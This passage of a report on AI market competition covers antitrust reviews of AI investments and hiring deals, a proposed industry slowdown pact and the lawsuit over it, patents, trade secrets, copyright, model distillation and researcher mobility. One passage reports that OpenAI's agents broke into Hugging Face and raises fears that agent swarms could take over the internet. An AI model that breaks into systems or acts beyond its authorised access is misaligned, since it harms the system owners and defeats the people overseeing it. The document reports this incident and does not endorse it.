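The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, began a study of AI partnerships in January 2024. It demanded documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits, some exclusivity, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it hard for a developer to change cloud providers and could give the cloud company sensitive information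 about a competitor. The study was not an enforcement case, and it ended without an order.

European regulators asked whether any of the investments amounted to a merger:

| Investment | Regulator's decision | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024: Microsoft had not acquired control | None ordered |
| Amazon in Anthropic | UK, September 2024: the deal was outside its merger rules | None ordered |
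| Google in Anthropic | UK, November 2024: Google had not gained material influence | None ordered |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | UK, March 2025: Microsoft had influence but not control | None ordered, though the terms had loosened during the review |

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and in January 2025 it stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Regulatory pressure may have contributed to both. OpenAI also wanted more computing power than Microsoft was supplying, so the exclusive arrangement might have ended anyway.

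Whether an investor controls a company is a poor test of whether the investment weakens competition. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. When Google loses a dollar of profit to Anthropic, it recovers about 14 cents through its stake, so it has slightly less reason to compete for customers. However, OpenAI and Anthropic needed this kind of investment to challenge Google, so a 2019 ban on it might have left Google with fewer rivals.

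### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A large company can also absorb a startup without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June. Google made similar deals with Character.AI in August 2024, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025, for about $2.4 billion. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip designer Groq and hire its leaders, reportedly for $20 billion.

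In each case the startup continued to exist, at least legally. American law requires companies to notify the agencies before a large purchase of shares or assets, but hiring a startup's staff is not such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't count as one. The agencies may therefore learn of the deal from the news after the engineers have moved, and a court is unlikely to order the engineers to return.

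The UK's Competition and Markets Authority ruled in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger in substance. It allowed the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The decision established that British merger law can apply to these arrangements, but Microsoft did not have to change anything. The later deals, several of which involved stronger targets than Inflection, suggest that the decision did little to deter companies.

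### Nvidia and the open cases

The clearest case of enforcement changing a company's plans came before ChatGPT. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose basic processor designs Nvidia's competitors also use. Nvidia abandoned the $40 billion purchase two months later.

Later inquiries achieved less. French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and in 2024 the Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia made it hard for customers to buy other companies' chips. Neither inquiry had produced formal charges by the end of 2025. The European Commission examined Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among chips, and approved it without conditions in December 2024.

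*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes several matters that were still open at the beginning of December 2026. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which now competes in data-centre chips while controlling blueprints that its competitors need. The FTC kept Nvidia from controlling those blueprints by blocking its merger with Arm, but Arm has since gained a similar reason to disadvantage its customers.

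The Justice Department is also asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open-weight models. The worry is that Nvidia could steer developers towards its CUDA software, which runs only on Nvidia chips. Nvidia has voluntarily promised to keep the site open and neutral between chipmakers, which is the only visible change in its conduct so far.

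Nvidia has a good reason to keep open-weight models plentiful, because people need chips to run them. The purchase might therefore strengthen competition among model developers while weakening it among chipmakers. Ten civil society organisations made a similar point when they warned European authorities that Europe could come to depend on a chipmaker instead of on model developers.

The Commission may be unable to review Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Bologa explains that at least two of the merging firms must normally each have more than €250 million in EU turnover, while Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is $150 million. Nvidia is paying 86 times that revenue, which suggests that revenue is a poor measure of the site's importance. Nvidia has challenged the Commission's right to review the Run:ai deal, which also fell below the threshold, and an EU court is due to rule in December. If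 Nvidia wins, large companies will find it easier to buy small AI firms before those firms have many sales.

American antitrust enforcement also has problems. In mid-2026 Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, took direct charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that the Justice Department and the FTC have both lost experienced staff.

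### The proposal to slow down together

In September 2026 the debate turned to whether the leading developers may agree to compete less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly. The plan has three steps: developers would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

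Amodei gives two reasons: recursive self-improvement has made AI advance much faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to competitors that did not, which is a good reason for companies to slow down jointly. But section 1 exists to prevent conduct such as agreements among competitors to hold back their products.

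Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared, 12 September. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

Amodei had written in an essay that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint uses no leaked documents. The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted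 in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law likewise allows competitors to lobby together for a rule that slows them all down, and Congress may pass it, but the competitors may not agree among themselves to impose it.

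Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule against competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the society could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. Others believe courts can distinguish a narrow safety standard from a cartel under existing law.

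Few of those experts wanted an exemption, but most would welcome guidance, perhaps in a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would help less than it seems to, because private plaintiffs could still sue, as they did in the September case.

The government was hostile to an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency". He was giving his personal view and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption, which goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. The difference matters because developers can warn each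 other that a training method produces dangerous agents without restricting anyone's output, while agreeing on release dates restricts it directly. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest their own structure for safety talks.

### Would a slowdown fix the leaders in place?

Critics told NPR that a slowdown could consolidate the leaders' power just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Whether it would depends on who has to slow down. If the leaders halve their speed and a follower three months behind keeps to its old one, the follower draws level in six months. If everyone halves their speed, the gap in ability stays the same, and the follower takes six months just to reach the leaders' current level. A pact that bound only the leaders would therefore help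 their competitors, unless followers depend so heavily on copying the leaders that they slow down too.

The closest followers are Chinese, though, and Amodei also wants to keep the export controls that limit their supply of chips. A pact combined with tighter controls could slow the leaders and the followers together. Amodei's essay lists as a benefit of coordination that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but if no leader loses its commercial advantage, the leaders also keep their positions.

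A slowdown would also save the companies money by restraining the spending race that Sutton's theory describes. Cutting the industry's $102.5 billion of annual spending on model development by a fifth would save about $20 billion a year. The companies would therefore have a reason to prolong the slowdown after the danger had passed, so someone else should decide when it ends. This doesn't show that the safety concerns are insincere, and the lawsuit doesn't claim that they are.

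On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that avoided the question of how fast AI should be developed. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord left open whether Congress should later make the promises law.

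In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI development. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But the rules could become a barrier to entry.

### Safety rules and small developers

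Compliance costs that don't grow with sales weigh most on small firms. If a developer had to pay ten evaluators $400,000 a year each, it would spend $4 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and 40% for one with $10 million.

Lawmakers can exempt small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A startup building software on someone else's model is far below both limits. The rules are more likely to burden a company trying to become the fourth or fifth frontier developer, because it must meet them in full well before it earns as much as the leaders.

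Open-weight developers of any size could struggle to comply with a rule that required them to control how people use their models. A closed supplier can watch for misuse and withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Such a rule could in effect ban open weights and remove a source of competition that holds prices down.

Large companies may also influence the rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears are probably genuine but argues that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, which already follows the practices it wants the government to require of others. Karpf argues that evaluators embedded at Anthropic would soon apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth as much as the staff around them.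 If they earned the same, he expects the money to come from people with large investments in Anthropic. He says bank supervisors are different because the government requires banks to accept them and can fine the banks heavily.

This is a strong objection to evaluators whom the companies choose and can dismiss. It is weaker against a public agency that charges all large developers a fee and hires its own inspectors, although good inspectors would still get tempting offers from the companies they inspect.

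### What a fall in the market would do

Bankruptcies could reduce the number of AI companies faster than any merger wave in good times. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that unless regulators act first, dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust like those the railways went through. After the panic of 1893, lines with about a quarter of America's track went into receivership. Bankers reorganised many of them into larger systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled roughly two-thirds of the track.

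Merger law is weakest in a slump. American agencies may allow an otherwise unlawful merger if the target is about to fail, cannot reorganise in bankruptcy, and has found no buyer that would do less harm to competition. After a collapse in AI shares, the largest companies may be the only ones with enough cash to buy failing AI firms.

In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges governments to prepare now to deny bailouts to large technology firms. Refusing bailouts would stop taxpayers from propping up the incumbents, but it would also put more weakened companies up for sale, which makes strict merger rules more important.

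A bust could help newcomers too, because bankrupt companies' data centres sell cheaply and their engineers look for work. Regulators could favour new entrants by requiring a failing developer to offer its chips and models in separate lots that several smaller buyers could afford.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Stop leaders from buying followers, including through stakes and hiring deals | Cannot touch a lead won by research |
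| Interoperability | Let customers take their records and agents to another supplier | Needs another supplier that is good enough |
| Utility-style regulation | Cap prices and require equal service for all customers | Regulators must guess how much profit research needs |
| Public option | Have a government pay for its own model or computing centre | Costs billions and may fall behind |
| Splitting layers | Stop one company from owning, say, both a model and the applications that compete on it | Cuts off money from other layers |

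Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing for now, even if AI companies acquire some market power. They argue that intervention could raise prices and lower quality in the long run by reducing the reward for innovation. They think price and quality regulation would do the most harm.

The paper is probably right that price caps could discourage investment in AI. In its example, a developer spends $1 billion on training a model and $5 billion on running it, so prices must be 20% above running cost to break even. But if only one training project in three succeeds, the developer has to recover $3 billion from the successful one, and prices must be 60% above running cost. A regulator who looked only at the successful model would set the cap too low, and investors would stop funding the next model.

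Goldstein and Salib's argument does not work against merger control, because it relies on fast followers to keep the leaders in check, and a leader that buys its followers removes that check. Interoperability is also cheap and does little to reduce the reward for a better model. It would especially help small customers, because switching costs them more per hour of AI they use.

Separating the layers of the AI industry would end a supplier's incentive to harm applications that compete with its own. Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, worries, for example, that a dominant cloud provider could give its own AI cheaper or better access to computing power. But complete separation would also have prevented Amazon from investing in Anthropic. A rule requiring cloud companies to treat all developers equally would still allow such investments, though someone would have to enforce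 it.

A public option is more practical if it doesn't have to match the leading models. On the cost trends that Goldstein and Salib cite, staying a year behind costs about an eighth as much as leading. If a leading model costs $8 billion, a group of governments could train one a year behind it for about $1 billion. Small firms could then use the public model if private companies stopped releasing open ones.

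Those who would do nothing for now also assume that governments will be able to act later. Narechania replies that a consolidated monopolist would be better able to fight regulation than today's companies are. If AI research began to accelerate itself inside one company, a remedy that took five years would come much too late. This favours remedies that would do little harm if the danger never appears, such as earlier notice of staff-and-licence deals, over price regulation of a market where several companies still compete.

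### Governments as buyers

Governments can also keep competitors in business by buying from them. In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts, although hiring only one company looked cheaper. After Boeing's capsule malfunctioned in 2024, NASA brought its crew home in a SpaceX capsule.

The US Defense Department did something similar in AI in July 2025, when it gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than 0.5% of what businesses now spend on AI in a year. Orders of that size will not keep a frontier developer in business, but they could support a smaller developer that makes models for, say, hospitals or government computers with no internet connection.

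A government that chooses suppliers can also exclude them. According to Parekh, in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A business that depended on one of those models would have needed a second supplier while it was unavailable or restricted, whether or not the first supplier had market power.

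## How far knowledge spreads: patents, secrets, copying and the movement of researchers

A company that reached AGI lawfully and wasn't broken up by a government could still lose its monopoly if rivals learned its methods. They could read its patents, hire its engineers, train on its model's answers or work out the methods themselves. The company would have to block most of these routes, because a rival might need only one or two.

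### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years after filing, even if they invented the same thing independently. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works. Patenting the last step towards AGI would therefore reveal it to every competitor, including those in countries where the owner held no patent. The patent would also be hard to enforce, because rivals train their models inside their own data centres, where the owner cannot see which methods they use.

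Some leading AI developers file few patents. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports that Samsung filed 682 US applications in 2025, Google 671 and Microsoft 585, while OpenAI filed 27 and Anthropic seven. xAI and DeepSeek filed none for AI. Menlo estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together receive 86% of business spending on API access, so their own patents can hardly explain their market position.

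An American appeals court made AI patents harder to get in 2025 by ruling in *Recentive v. Fox* that applying ordinary machine learning to a new field is not enough for a patent. Bloomberg's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started* (2026), an article by a patent lawyer, counts more than 32,000 patents granted in 2025 in a class that covers machine learning, but only 53 US lawsuits over patents in that class that year. In most cases with an outcome, the two sides settled, the owner dropped the claim, or the court found the patent invalid. The article predicts many more suits, as happened with smartphones.

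Several recent suits came from outside patent holders rather than rival developers. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) describes a claim against OpenAI over five patents. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas company sued Anthropic in November over attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh how relevant the parts of a text are to each other. *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has sued a cloud company for the third time since May. If these plaintiffs want royalties, a company with billions in revenue can pay them, but a ten-person firm might not survive a suit that cost $3 million to defend.

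The large developers have mostly not enforced their patents against one another. Google received a US patent on the transformer in 2019, yet OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on that design. OpenAI pledged in 2024 to use its patents only defensively, with exceptions for anyone who made claims against it or engaged in harmful activities. Crouch (2024) suspected in *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?* that these exceptions made the pledge more a publicity exercise than a commitment.

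Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the drug company Genentech have since set up a foundation whose members license their patents on foundation models to one another. According to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*, the companies involved have filed or bought more than 33,000 patents of all kinds since 2019. The arrangement protects members from being sued by one another over foundation-model patents. It would become a barrier to entry if newcomers had to pay a high price to join and members sued those who stayed out.

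### Trade secrets and unpublished methods

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. Protection can last for ever, but it ends if the secret gets out, and it doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently. *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, says trade secrecy is often the most natural protection for training data, but that it is imperfect and companies should combine it with contracts and technical controls.

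Owners also have to define exactly what the secret is. The Bloomberg article describes a software company that lost a case against a competitor because it had not defined its secrets clearly enough. This requirement is difficult for an AI developer, whose advantage may consist of hundreds of small choices about data and training. Courts do act against plain theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied.

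Developers also publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, and cited competition as well as safety as the reason. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. A team led from Stanford scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the companies and indicators had changed somewhat.

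Chinese developers have partly filled the gap. DeepSeek published several of the methods that made its models cheap to train and run, and anyone can use those methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that publishing methods also helps the leaders, because they read their rivals' papers and have more computing power to apply what they learn.

### Copyright and training data

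Copyright could favour large developers if all developers had to pay for the text their models learn from. American trial courts have not settled whether they must. The fair use exception lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some cases. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it covered Anthropic's training on books, but not its keeping a library of pirated books. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge decided a similar case in Meta's favour because the authors suing it had presented weak evidence, but he suggested that training without permission would often be illegal.

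Buying those 500,000 books at $20 each would have cost about $10 million, and Alsup's ruling allowed Anthropic to scan and train on books it had bought. If higher courts agree with him, books will not be much of a barrier even for a developer with a modest budget.

News archives and online forum posts are harder to buy as standard products. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A licence at $50 million a year would add about 1% to the costs of a developer that spends $5 billion a year, but one year's fee would be about nine times the cost of DeepSeek's training run for V3. Flat fees therefore favour rich firms, while a licence priced as a share of revenue would not, provided the publisher sold it to everyone.

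Being sued is expensive even before anyone has to pay damages. In 2020, Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Ross closed the next year because of the cost of the case, and a judge didn't reject its main fair-use argument until 2025. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports new claims in November 2026 against the companies behind xAI's Grok. Unlike Ross, these companies can afford to fight for years.

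### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a developer learn from a leader's model without hiring the leader's staff or reading its papers. The developer sends the stronger model many prompts, such as programming tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that the word once referred only to training the weaker model to learn the probability that the stronger one gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough information to do this.

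*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with a small open-weight model that initially solved 0.76% of a set of school maths problems. Training it on questions and final answers alone raised this to 3.43%, while training it on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On harder problems, the gain was much smaller. The best score was 16%, compared with 11% for training on final answers alone. Most of the benefit on the easier problems came from training on the reasoning, which gives developers an incentive to hide their models' reasoning.

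OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. For years this rule had little effect. According to Interconnects, academics worried about it in 2022 and 2023, but nobody enforced it against smaller model builders. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains why the law gives leading AI developers little protection beyond their contracts with users. Copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers usually have no copyright. Copying the answers does not in itself use a patented method. The answers are not secret, since anyone with an account can get them. Breaking a website's terms is not normally hacking under American law, but using false identities to regain access after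 the company has closed an account may be.

In 2026 the leading AI firms tried to stop distillation by controlling access to their models. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). By April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about such attempts through an industry body, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

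US politicians also responded to distillation. The White House promised to act, and one expert said that sharing information could help companies tell distillation from ordinary requests (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*). A House committee advanced a bill that would allow sanctions. In October, two members of Congress proposed that the federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

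These defences may harm innocent customers. Suppose 100 of a supplier's 100,000 heavy users are distilling its model, and its detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The detector will flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. American agencies advise suppliers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so a small firm that sends thousands of similar requests could get worse service without knowing why.

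### How much do followers depend on copying?

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, say in a joint advisory (2026) that distillation is the core of six Chinese developers' strategy. The agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish, but some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Even if the agencies meant later versions of V3 and R1, neither American model was on sale during the period they give.

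They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot unveiled K3 in July.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a think tank concerned with technology and national security, collects Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude:

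| Developer | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

The number of exchanges each developer had with Claude does not match its success. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek, with by far the fewest exchanges, makes some of China's most powerful models. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, considers DeepSeek's use negligible but estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. However, the counts cover only Claude, and only the accounts that Anthropic found.

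In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a follower get close to the leader's general ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. If the saving were threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could do about as well as a rival that had three-tenths and did not use distillation.

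Very small models cannot learn everything from a larger model's answers. DeepSeek trained a series of smaller models on answers from R1, which scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.1% and the 1.5-billion-parameter version 33.8%.

Changes in training also limit what distillation can do. Lambert explains that distillation helps most early in training, when a model learns from worked examples, especially in a field new to its developer. During reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model has to learn from its own attempts, which the developer must pay to generate. As developers spend more on that stage, copied answers contribute less to the finished model. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, likewise doubts that Chinese developers would lose much if distillation stopped.

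There is now a little evidence of what happens when distillation becomes harder. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but instead released GLM-5.4, an improvement on an existing model. The Business Times cites an unnamed person who blames the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, the safeguards helped delay Z.ai by some months but did not stop its progress.

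Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that followers can stay six to twelve months behind for 5% to 10% of what American companies spend. The cost trends that Goldstein and Salib cite would let a follower a year behind spend only about an eighth as much as the leader even without copying, so such low spending is not necessarily a sign of it.

Firms behind the frontier can also train their models on answers from open-weight models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its own base model but used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the next stage of training. This was legal, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would have forbidden the same use of GPT or Claude. Sequoia invests in technology companies, so it has an interest in which models they may use. Lambert says the strongest model is often not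 the best one to train on, which makes an open model slightly behind the frontier a reasonable substitute for a frontier model.

A leader could cut off distillation almost completely by withdrawing its API and using the model only in its own products. Interconnects argues that no leading company will do this soon, because it would lose too many customers. Withdrawing the API would hurt firms that build applications on the model far more than it would hurt followers, which could still learn from open models.

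### Who can hire the researchers

Much of what a developer knows, such as which experiments failed and which details of a training run matter, never appears in a paper or a model's answers. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, unless their employer can prevent the move. Researchers are "captured" if pay, contracts, equity, access to computing power or research funding ties them to one firm.

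Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Famous researchers get far more. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, had turned down a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta two months after turning it down.

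Meta made such offers because it had fallen behind, so high pay moved knowledge towards a follower in this case, even though the offers look like capture. The leader also has the harder task, since it must keep everyone who knows a method, while a rival may need to hire only one of them. If 200 people know it and each has a 1% chance of leaving for a rival in a given year, the chance that at least one goes is about 87%. One person seldom knows the whole process, so rivals try to hire teams, sometimes through staff-and-licence deals that are hard to bring under merger law.

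Employees who receive shares only after several years have a reason to stay. OpenAI's exit documents threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. The terms became public in 2024, and OpenAI dropped them after an outcry. A stock-market listing such as Anthropic's weakens the incentive to stay, because employees who can sell their shares can afford to leave or found a competitor.

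A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such clauses since the nineteenth century. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all of them nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Florida, by contrast, passed a law that year allowing non-competes of up to four years for highly paid staff. Chinese law allows up to two years if the employer pays compensation. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some researchers not to work for a competitor for up to a year.

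Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to compare inventors there with inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes. After the repeal, Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to the others. The effect on AI could be larger than this figure suggests, because an engineer who has to wait twelve months before joining a competitor arrives with knowledge of models that open-weight developers may already have matched.

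**Computing power and research funding.** Universities could in principle train researchers who owe nothing to any company. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson showed in the journal *Science* in 2023 how far this had ceased to be true:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New American AI PhDs who went into industry | 21% (2004) | about 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
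| Largest AI models built by industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |

All these figures predate ChatGPT. The share of papers with industry co-authors is also an imperfect measure of how much academics depend on companies, because it leaves out those who receive a company's money or computing credits but don't write papers with its staff.

Academics now depend on companies for models as well. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models researchers use in papers about language models. In papers that used a single family of models, Chinese families made up 60.5% of open-weight use, and Alibaba's Qwen alone made up nearly half. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of papers and OpenAI's open model in 0.7%. A company that stopped publishing its weights could therefore disrupt much university research, though it could not take back models already downloaded.

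Public computing can reduce this dependence. The developers of Olmo 3, a fully open model, produced training data using millions of hours of chip time on a government supercomputer and Microsoft cloud credits from a federal programme. According to Interconnects, they could not have afforded the chips on their own.

Researchers move a great deal despite these ties. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

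Some researchers leave to start competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and others started Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in France. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months one of its models ranked among the top three. Korinek and Vipra saw this as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. xAI later struggled to turn two enormous data centres into a leading business, which suggests that staying competitive was harder than entering.

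### Rediscovery, and research without researchers

Secrecy has not preserved a long lead in AI so far. GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model when it came out in March 2023, and OpenAI never published how it built the model. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original version. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

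Rivals in these cases knew that the result was possible, so they knew where to focus their effort. A company that announced AGI would give its rivals the same information. But rediscovering a method takes time, and Epoch AI notes that even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently cannot copy everything they need.

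A leaked memo from a Google engineer claimed in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection against open-source developers. The Brookings paper disagreed, arguing that barriers at the frontier were high. The memo was right that others would soon match the models of 2023, but less right about the frontier, where the need for computing power has kept the number of competitors small even though methods spread.

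Keeping knowledge from rivals therefore doesn't seem to be enough for a monopoly as long as people do the research. If AI did most of the research inside one company, fewer people would understand the methods. With ten such people instead of 200, and the same 1% chance each year that any one of them leaves for a rival, the yearly chance that at least one leaves falls from 87% to about 10%. The AI systems doing the research wouldn't change employers, and the company could keep its best model in-house so that nobody else could train a model on its outputs. It might also make thousands of small improvements, which are harder to guess from outside than one large idea.

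Rivals' AI would also speed up rediscovery, if they had enough chips to run it. A company that had automated its research would keep its methods in files instead of people's heads, so a single theft could expose more than any engineer remembers.

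## Business registrations and startup data: are more small firms being founded?

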